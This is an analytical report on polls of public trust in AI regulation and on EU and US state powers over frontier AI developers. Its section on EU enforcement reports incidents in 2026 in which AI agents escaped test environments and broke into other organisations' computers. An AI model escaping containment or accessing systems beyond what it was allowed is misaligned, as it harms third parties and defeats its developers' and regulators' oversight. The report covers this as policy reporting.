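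Pew's 44% and the 31% from Ipsos, a polling company whose data appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), come from different questions and samples. Ipsos asked specifically about the government, and about responsibility rather than effectiveness. Unlike Pew, it relies mainly on opt-in online panels. Nobody has tested how much each of these differences matters. Timing cannot explain the gap, because Pew interviewed Americans from 24 to 30 March 2025, within Ipsos's interview period of 21 March to 4 April.

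In a CBS News poll of 2,064 adults, two-thirds expected government policy on AI to fail. Majorities of Democrats and independents held this view, while Republicans were divided. The two-thirds include people who think the government could never oversee AI and people who think it could but won't try. The second view is reasonable when the president says openly that he doesn't want to hold the industry back.

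People can also lack confidence in government oversight for opposite reasons, because some expect too little regulation and others expect so much that it holds back a useful technology. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% were concerned about too little regulation and 21% about too much. Stanford HAI's figures on federal regulation show a smaller gap in the same direction, with 41% fearing too little and 27% too much. Most of the distrust therefore probably comes from people who want more regulation, but a sizeable minority of Americans fear too much of it, so distrust does not always mean support for a stronger regulator.

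None of these questions mentions frontier developers. When Pew asked people in February 2026 what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned agents, systems that act on their own. Someone thinking of ChatGPT may judge the government on how it handles privacy or the use of AI for homework. They might answer differently if asked whether officials could find out that a company was training a dangerous model.

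None of these polls found that a majority of Americans have at least some trust in their government or country to regulate AI. The share ranged from 25% to 44%, depending on the question.

### Trust in other countries

In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). Trust was highest in India, at 89%, followed by Indonesia at 74% and Israel at 72%. About two-thirds or more of adults in Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and South Africa also trusted their country. Trust was lowest in Greece, at 22%. The median is the middle country's figure, so it does not account for differences in population.

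Ipsos surveyed 30 countries and got an average of 54%. The similarity between this and Pew's headline figure is mostly luck, because the surveys covered different sets of countries and their results often differ widely where they overlap. Pew's figure is 24 points higher than Ipsos' in India (89% and 65%) and 13 points higher in the United States. Pew found about two-thirds or more in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, while Ipsos found between 46% and 49%. Of the countries mentioned here, only Indonesia has nearly the same result in both surveys (74% and 76%).

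In these surveys, Americans are among the people who least trust their government to oversee AI, but they may not be the most doubtful in the world. The United States is last in the Ipsos data at 31%, but Japan has 32% and Hungary 33%. Ipsos interviewed about 770 people per country on average. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the three countries are effectively tied. In Pew's survey, the United States was well above Greece, which Ipsos did not cover.

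The highest figures in the Ipsos data come from Southeast Asia, with Singapore at 81%, Indonesia at 76%, Malaysia at 73% and Thailand at 70%. Most of Western Europe falls between 39% (Great Britain) and 55% (Spain and Switzerland).

Pew also asked people whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. A median of 53% trusted the EU and 34% did not, compared with 37% and 48% for the United States and 27% and 60% for China. Trust in the EU was only slightly higher among its own members (a median of 54%) than in the other countries (48%). Americans trusted the EU about as much as the United States (43% and 44%), but fewer distrusted the EU (40% and 47%). More people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, while only 7% trusted it in Japan.

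Few of these people have probably compared European, American and Chinese law, and their answers mostly follow their general opinion of each power. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Trust also varies with ideology. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 15% on the left. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU, compared with 78% of other Germans.

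Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their own country to regulate AI. The American pattern is therefore common, though the size of the Democrats' shift is striking. People who are enthusiastic about AI also tend to trust their country more to regulate it. In Greece, people who were mainly excited about AI were 35 percentage points more likely to do so than people who were mainly concerned. It is unclear from the survey which came first. People may relax about AI because they think someone competent is in charge, or they may see little need for strict regulation and so be easily satisfied with the existing rules.

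### What high trust can mean

India has the highest trust in Pew's survey and some of the lowest awareness of AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that only 14% of Indian adults had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with around half in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Yet 71% of Indians had "a lot" of trust in their country to regulate it. Even if everyone who had heard a lot about AI was also very trusting, that leaves

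71% − 14% = 57%

of Indian adults who had a lot of trust in the regulation of something they had heard little or nothing about.

Most airline passengers trust the aviation authority without knowing what it does. Similarly, a person who thinks her government handles most things well has some reason to expect the same with AI. But when she says she trusts the government to oversee AI, she is expressing a view of government in general. Her answer contains almost no information about AI oversight, and it could change quickly after the first serious accident.

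Germans have heard a great deal about AI, and about two-thirds of them trust their country to regulate it, so low awareness does not explain high trust everywhere. Ipsos' figure for India is lower than Pew's, but the two surveys used different wording, so the gap is weak evidence that Indians lose trust as they learn more about AI.

Fear may also lead people to say they trust the government. Pew interviewed people in person in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Turkey and five other countries. Where a government punishes its critics, people have good reason to tell a stranger at the door that they trust the authorities, whatever they think. Telephone interviews carry a similar risk, since the caller has the respondent's number. An online form may feel safer, unless the respondent suspects that the state can read it.

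Researchers can reduce the effect of fear on people's answers with a list experiment. They randomly split the sample in half, then show one group four harmless statements and the other group the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to regulate AI". Participants report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.5, about 50% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though hardly anyone has revealed their own view. Pew and Ipsos asked their questions directly, so nobody knows how much fear raised the levels of trust they reported.

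Fear of criticising the government may inflate reported trust only modestly, because AI regulation sounds technical and doubting it is less dangerous than criticising a president by name. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, but only 48% of Turks told Ipsos that they trusted their government on AI, which is below the international average. Many Turks evidently felt able not to claim that they trusted it, at least online.

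Singapore's 81% is harder to interpret. Its government has a strong reputation for competence but also restricts political speech, so the figure could reflect well-placed trust, caution about criticizing the government, or both. There is no figure for China because Pew did not survey people there and the AI Index leaves it out of its chart of trust in government, although the Index includes Chinese answers to other Ipsos questions. These surveys therefore measure domestic trust in the United States but not in China, the other country with leading AI companies.

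### Trust in companies

Americans doubt AI companies nearly as much as they doubt the government. In Pew's 2026 survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That share was the same in 2024, but the gap between the parties has grown. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally doubtful in 2024, and by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more doubtful. The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks companies by reputation, shows a similar shift. According to The Washington Times (2026), Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats have since become more hostile and Republicans more favourable.

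Only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in a poll by Gallup and Bentley University, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. That question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and employers. In the CBS News poll, large majorities thought AI companies were promoting the use of AI to gain power for themselves and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier.

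More Americans doubt the government (67%) than doubt the companies (59%), but the two figures measure confidence in different tasks. A diner can trust a restaurant to cook safely more than they trust the health inspector to catch restaurants that don't, and still want inspections. So the gap doesn't by itself support the argument, which opponents of heavy regulation could make, that companies should regulate themselves.

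At least 26% of Americans lack confidence in both the government and the companies, since the shares who lack confidence in each, 67% and 59%, add up to 126%. The same calculation gives at least 39% of Democrats and at least 14% of Republicans. The true shares are probably much higher, because people who distrust one large institution often distrust others.

### Trust in the political parties

Neither American party has persuaded the public that it can handle AI. The largest group in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll trusted neither party. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters about seven months earlier had a similar result (Newsmax, 2026). Yet nearly everyone chose a party in an April 2026 poll of 1,001 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.

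| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Neither | Both the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | 19% | 20% | 33% | 24% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 51% | 46% | Not reported | Not reported |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 23% | 21% | 39% | Nearly 2 in 10 |

The Fox News poll asked which party would handle AI better and reported no share for "neither", so people who thought little of both seem to have picked the one they disliked less. The higher shares for both parties in April therefore do not reflect a swing in public opinion that had reversed by September. The figures in the last column may not be comparable either, because AP-NORC's respondents said they trusted both parties equally, while those who told NBC the parties were "about the same" may have meant equally bad.

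Party supporters are less likely to say their own party would handle AI better when a poll lets them choose neither. In the Fox News poll, which offered only the two parties, 84% of Republicans chose their own. In the AP-NORC poll, which also let people choose neither, only about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats chose their own party, and roughly 3 in 10 in each party chose neither, according to the Los Angeles Times.

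President Trump's ratings on AI are poor, but the Democrats have gained little from them. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, nearly three times the share who preferred the Democrats on the issue. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports similar results from a survey the following week. A majority disapproved, but the Democrats' advantage was small, and many people trusted neither party or were unsure. Navigator advises progressive campaigners on messaging, so it had reason to look for a bigger lead.

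## Why is trust in government oversight of AI low?

Much of the distrust probably has little to do with AI. Americans have had a low opinion of their government for decades, and people in most countries trust a government less when they oppose the party in charge. The evidence is strongest for these two causes, but they don't explain all of the distrust. Most Americans also think the government has done too little about AI, and some of its dealings with the industry look too friendly. It is reasonable to doubt that officials have the expertise or that lawmakers can act quickly enough, but there is less evidence that ordinary people have these doubts in mind when they answer a poll.

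### Distrust of government in general

Indians' high trust in government oversight of AI probably reflects their opinion of the government as a whole more than what they know about AI oversight. The same may be true of Americans' low trust.

Most of the decline in Americans' trust in the federal government happened nearly half a century before ChatGPT. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that in 1958, 73% of Americans trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. That share reached 77% in 1964, then fell during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, to 36% by the end of 1974. It has since recovered only for short periods, such as the months after the attacks of September 2001. It has not risen above 30% since 2007, and in September 2025 it was 17%.

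People in other rich democracies trust their governments only somewhat more than Americans do. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed people in 33 of its member countries. On average, 40% trusted their national government and 43% did not, according to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026). The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service, an American nonprofit, asked Americans the same question. Its *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% expressed trust, which would place the United States 31st of 39 countries.

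The OECD also asked whether the government would regulate new technologies, "for example artificial intelligence", appropriately. On average, 42% thought this likely, close to the 40% who trusted their government in general. If people particularly doubted the government's ability to regulate AI, the share expecting appropriate regulation should have been well below the share who trusted their government. The comparison is rough, because AI was only an example in the question and an average can hide large differences between countries.

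General distrust doesn't settle a person's view of AI, however. In February 2025, 17% of Americans trusted Washington most of the time. A month later, in another Pew survey, 44% had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. Even if everyone in the first group also belonged to the second, that leaves

44% − 17% = 27%

of Americans who trusted their country on AI without usually trusting Washington. The AI question was easier to say yes to, since "some" trust was enough, so the real difference in attitude may be smaller. People also distinguish between tasks. In the OECD countries, 51% thought their government was ready to protect lives in a large emergency, but only 34% thought it balanced the interests of present and future generations well.

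### Dislike of the party in power

A voter who thinks the president is dishonest or incompetent has reason to doubt the agencies he controls. Bell finds that since the 1970s, trust in government has been consistently higher among supporters of the president's party. In May 2024, under Joe Biden, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the federal government. By September 2025, under Donald Trump, 9% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans did. Trust among Democrats was the lowest on record, and among liberal Democrats it was 5%.

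Confidence in the government on AI moved in the same directions as general trust in government over roughly the same period, but by somewhat less. Doubts about the government on AI rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans, while general trust fell by 26 points among Democrats and rose by 15 among Republicans. The questions used different scales, so the sizes of these changes are only loosely comparable, but we would expect this pattern if many people answered the AI question by thinking of the president.

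Party explains who distrusts the government much better than it explains why so many people do. Suppose that everyone's own party could somehow hold the White House at once. In Pew's surveys, 54% of Democrats doubted the government on AI under Biden in 2024, and 61% of Republicans doubted it under Trump in 2026. Weighting these figures by the parties' shares of the 2026 sample gives

(0.49 × 54% + 0.45 × 61%) / 0.94 ≈ 57%.

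So a majority would still have little or no confidence, though a smaller one than the actual 67%. By this estimate, dislike of the party in power accounts for about 10 of the 67 points. The estimate combines data from two dates, and other things changed between them, including AI itself.

AI is also less partisan than most issues. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than him in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. In each party, 22% thought she would have done about the same as Trump on AI regulation, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

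Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, but past results suggest that this won't raise their supporters' trust. People seem to judge the government mainly by the president. About 20% of Democrats trusted Washington both shortly before and shortly after their party took Congress in 2006, and their trust stayed at about 15% when the party won the House in 2018. Republican trust rose from 13% to 24% after the party won the House in 2010, but was back at 13% within a year.

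### The impression that government is doing too little

People can trust officials to be honest and capable and still conclude, after years without a comprehensive national AI law, that those officials won't act. In the Annenberg survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted from 17 February to 20 March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said it had done too little.

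People who fear AI are more likely to say the government has done too little, but many optimists agree. Among those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% held this view, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect.

The figure for independents is uncertain. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release gives 72%, but its full results, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), give 61% for the same survey. The full results count people who did not give a party as independents, which may explain the difference if the release left them out.

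Annenberg repeated the question from 16 June to 19 July, and 68% said "too little". Among the 1,241 people it interviewed both times, the share saying "too little" rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1), so the true share may not have changed. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points among the same people over the same months, so the survey could detect a large shift in opinion.

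In October 2026, Reuters and Ipsos found that 57% of voters thought the administration did not take the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. The two figures are close, so voters were probably dissatisfied with more than Trump himself, although his party also controlled Congress.

People had good reason to think the government was not acting. By mid-September 2026, several AI safety bills were before Congress, but none seemed to have enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

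A company that lets its AI break into another firm's computers may already be breaking the law, and a bad statute could be hard to repeal. People who accept these arguments for restraint wouldn't count the lack of new rules as a failure, but voters who don't will naturally expect little oversight.

Passing a law doesn't guarantee trust. Greece and Germany are both subject to the European Union's AI Act, yet in Pew's 2025 survey far fewer Greeks than Germans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. People who already distrust the government may also assume, without checking, that it has done nothing to regulate AI.

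Americans have not given up on Congress either. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* describes a CNBC survey in which 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32% wanted them to continue. Wanting companies to wait would make little sense if voters believed Congress could never write useful rules, so many people probably have more doubts about what their representatives are doing now than about their ability to regulate AI.

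### Closeness to the industry

People may also suspect that officials go easy on AI companies because they want the companies' money, investment or friendship. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) found that 32% of people in OECD countries thought their government would refuse a corporation's demand for a policy that could harm society, while 41% thought a refusal unlikely. Only 32% expected a politician to turn down a well-paid private job offered in return for a favour. The OECD has no figures for Americans, but recent American politics gives them many reasons for the same suspicion.

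Two networks of political groups with money from the AI industry opposed each other in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter oversight and has Anthropic among its backers, says it spent more than $63 million. CNBC found a smaller total for both sides, about $78.5 million, in federal filings up to 20 October. Nearly three-quarters of that was spent in primaries.

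One of those primaries was in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, ran for the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future's side spent about $8 million against him, and the other side spent about $15 million for him. He lost 39% to 35%.

The side that wanted stricter rules spent more, so this was not simply a case of the industry buying weak regulation. Leading the Future saw 41 of its 48 candidates win seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Voters could still find it unsettling that AI companies or their owners were helping to pay for both sides of the argument over AI regulation.

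Lobbying has had a clearer effect on chip sales. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China a chip it had designed for that market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in Washington for a reversal and met Trump in the Oval Office in July. Within days, Nvidia said the administration was changing course, according to The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. In December 2025, the administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

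Huang argued that American chips should be the world's standard and that leaving China's market to local rivals was a mistake. Many people who want America to win the race could accept that argument, and the administration may have changed its mind because it was persuaded. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether that was the reason or whether the administration was doing a favour for a friend.

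In November 2026, Trump intervened in the running of Nvidia itself. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the sequence:

- On 29 October, The New York Times reported that Huang had a close relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, whom US intelligence officials believed to be a Chinese asset.
- Huang acknowledged the affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November, after a report of a second affair, with an Nvidia executive. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days that followed.
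- On 17 November, the board said that it did not intend to bring him back.
- Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to change their minds, and by 23 November the board had reinstated him.

According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), Trump said of the board, "I convinced them." The board gave other reasons for Huang's return. It said that its meetings with him had convinced it that he was candid and able, and that senior government officials had assured it that he posed no risk to national security. It also had a strong commercial motive, since the share price rose by more than 30% on his return. Trump said that the falling share price had made the directors easier to persuade.

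Criticism came from both parties. The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026) quotes Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker and close Trump ally, who called the affair "a significant failure in the federal bureaucracy". YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026) reports that 60% of Americans disapproved of Trump's involvement and 19% approved in a poll from 27 to 30 November. Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal* describes voters' reaction as mixed.

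The reinstatement can't have caused the distrust that Pew, Annenberg and Reuters/Ipsos measured, because all their surveys came earlier. It is also a poor example of industry controlling government, since the government put pressure on a company. The affair gives more reason to doubt the administration's priorities than its power, because the administration changed the decision of one of the world's most valuable companies in a few days, without a new law. It could presumably use similar influence to get a developer to delay a dangerous model.

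Voters don't seem to want to exclude the industry from AI regulation either. Balara reports that in a May 2026 Fox News poll, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the federal government should. Some of them may have meant that companies should be held accountable for the harm they cause, not that they should write the rules.

### Doubts about technical competence

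A regulator needs people who understand frontier models, but anyone good at finding dangerous behaviour in them can probably earn far more at the companies that build them. Those companies also hold most of the information about these models, so a government that can't run its own tests has to rely on what developers choose to tell it, as the FAA relied on Boeing.

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which members of the House of Representatives launched in November 2026, illustrates this dependence. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes, according to Lau and colleagues. That may be faster than waiting for a formal inquiry, but some of those contacts could work for the company whose system failed.

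Most Americans doubt the government will regulate AI "effectively", according to Pew, which is some evidence that they doubt officials' competence. In the OECD countries, 42% of respondents thought that their government bases decisions on the best available evidence, and 37% thought this unlikely. But few polls ask whether people expect failure because officials don't understand AI or because officials won't act.

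Even specialists can struggle to tell incompetence from unwillingness. The Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers with them. The New York Times found that some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Officials may have lacked the information to notice those ties, or their superiors may have wanted the sales to go ahead regardless, and the approvals alone don't show which.

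The OECD's results suggest that politicians are a bigger problem for trust than technical staff. People in its member countries trust the civil service more than the national government, although civil servants do most of the technical work. If people's distrust came mainly from doubts about expertise, we might expect them to trust the civil service less. But the comparison covers government in general, and a civil service that issues passports well may still have nobody who can evaluate a frontier model.

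People can't give the government credit for AI tests they never hear about, even though its national security agencies may well have the best experts and the most secure computers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants a formal testing programme, told Roll Call that he thought the administration was already doing some testing informally. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, wants the Commerce Department rather than the security agencies to be responsible for AI safety, so that the public can see the work.

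### The pacing problem

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which is called the pacing problem. Even an honest and expert government might write rules for systems that are no longer in use when the rules take effect.

Acting earlier is also difficult because of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1910, for instance, cities could easily have planned around something other than the car, but hardly anyone foresaw suburbs where daily life is impossible without one.

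Opponents of early regulation can argue that a government writing rules for language models in 2020 would have misjudged which dangers mattered. Supporters can answer that by the time governments are certain, hospitals, banks and armies may already rely on the models.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, and chip exports show why. According to records that Lau and colleagues describe, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. At that point the government could still reverse an approval by cancelling the licence, but it can't reverse one once the chips are running in a data centre in China.

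The EU's AI Act gives an idea of the difference in speed. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, which is 1,929 days later. Over its full series, METR found that the length of task AI models can manage doubles every 196 days. That gives

1,929 / 196 ≈ 9.8 doublings,

or growth of about 900 times.

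This is an illustration, not a measurement of how outdated the Act is. METR's measure covers mainly software tasks, while the Act covers many uses of AI, and a 900-fold increase in task length doesn't make a rule 900 times worse. A duty to report serious accidents, for example, makes as much sense for a model that works for a minute as for one that works for a day. The choice of dates also makes the delay look as long as possible. European legislators revised the original proposal, adding rules for general-purpose models. Counting only from August 2024, when the Act entered into force, gives 3.7 doublings, or growth of about 13 times. But the 196-day doubling time may be too long for recent years, since METR found shorter doubling times for newer models.

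In the United States, Congress passed no AI law because its members disagreed about whether to have one. A faster legislature with the same disagreements would also have passed nothing, so slow procedure does not explain the situation very well. Officials can also make rules quickly when they want to. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and it didn't need an act of Congress to do so.

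It is also unclear how many people have the pacing problem in mind. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but they may still think the law could keep up. The EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement, yet people in the countries Pew surveyed in 2025 generally trusted the EU more than the United States to regulate AI effectively. This suggests that slowness isn't a major cause of distrust, although few people are likely to know how long the Act took.

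### Trying to separate the causes

The OECD's regressions are the most useful attempt to separate some of these causes, although they deal with trust in government generally. They estimate how much more likely people with one opinion are to hold another, comparing people in the same country with similar backgrounds and similar trust in other people. The OECD also accounted for whether people had voted, or would have voted, for a party in government, so dislike of the ruling party should not explain much of what it found.

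People who thought government decisions rest on good evidence were 6.0 points more likely than otherwise similar people to trust the national government. The difference was 4.2 points for those who thought the government balances the interests of present and future generations well, and 3.1 points for those who expected it to support people in an economic crisis. Trust was also higher among people who thought the government would resist harmful lobbying. If these opinions affect trust, a government's competence and its closeness to industry both matter, whatever people think of the ruling party.

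A sense of powerlessness may also lower trust. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that people who feel they have a say in what the government does are much more likely to trust it, but only 31% feel this way. Someone might think her government is competent, honest and working on AI rules, and still distrust it because nobody asked people like her what the rules should be.

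All of these results are correlations. A person who already trusts the government will tend to assume that it uses good evidence and resists lobbyists, so the same correlations would appear even if neither belief affected trust. Controlling for age, education or vote doesn't remove this problem. The OECD also looked at countries where trust had changed by at least four points between 2023 and 2025. In nearly all of them, changes in people's opinions of how the government makes decisions and treats the public accounted for at least 40% of the change in trust, but this is also only a correlation.

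The OECD didn't survey Americans, so its results may not apply to the country with the most prominent AI companies. A more direct approach would be to ask Americans who distrust the government on AI why they do, in their own words, and ask them again after a new law or a change of president. Annenberg is well placed to do this, since it re-interviewed 93% of its respondents within a few months, but none of its 2026 questions on AI were about trust in the government.

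## What can governments see and stop today?

Americans who doubt that their federal government can oversee frontier AI are mostly right. As of December 2026, it has no law written to let officials examine a frontier model or block its release. California can demand reports from developers, but its main AI safety law gives it no power to stop a model. The EU has much stronger powers. It can access a model's code and keep the model off the European market, though so far it has only asked questions. Nearly all these powers are weakest before a model's release, which is when several of 2026's worst incidents happened.

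### What the EU can demand

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable of large-scale harm. It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

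These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It enforces them through its AI Office. Under *Article 91* of the Act, as reproduced by the Commission, a developer must supply any information the Commission needs to check that the developer is obeying the law.

The European Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand up to the same access as the developer's own employees. That can include source code, the computers that run the model, and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing. METR, by contrast, could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it.

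If a test raises serious concern, *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request safety measures, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings. It then needs only a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and initial evidence that the developer broke the law.

A developer that refuses access, ignores a request for information or disobeys an order faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Losing the European market could cost far more. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expected more corrective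 orders than large fines in the first year.

But these orders apply only to the European market, so a company in San Francisco could withdraw a model from Europe and keep training and using it in its own offices.

### What the EU has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

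By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She admitted that it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

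Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Its sources were anonymous, and the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Virkkunen says that enforcement always starts with requests for information, and a court might overturn a fine that skipped the proper steps, so four months of questions doesn't prove that the EU is timid. However, campaigners worry about a slow start. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, as saying that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission also has to consider how the US might respond, since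 Trump has threatened the EU over the €890 million it fined Google under a different law.

A shortage of staff may be a bigger problem. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is only slightly more than METR employs, and they have to cover every major developer. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, it depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations.

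The AI Office has an anonymous channel for people who work with developers, and companies that build on someone else's model can file complaints. But the complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

The hardest legal question is whether the Act covers the 2026 break-ins. It exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers say this exemption applies to the incidents. A Commission official interpreted the exemption more narrowly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but it will if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as it says happened with Hugging Face. Another option, suggested by Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment.

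The European Commission's argument is easier to make for a model that a developer already uses in its own business. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. No court has considered any of this, so it is uncertain whether the EU has the power to act on a model still in testing.

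### What American states can demand

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the main American law on frontier AI. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
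| **Training compute above which the main safety duties apply** | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| **Annual revenue above which the fullest duties apply** | No threshold | $500 million | $500 million |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

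SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the EU may struggle to reach. Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from that use. The state can therefore learn something about a model before its public release. But the developer makes the assessment and writes the summary, and SB 53 doesn't give officials access to the model to check it.

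The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and security, but it means Californians can't easily tell whether officials read the summaries carefully. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual report on the incidents it hears about.

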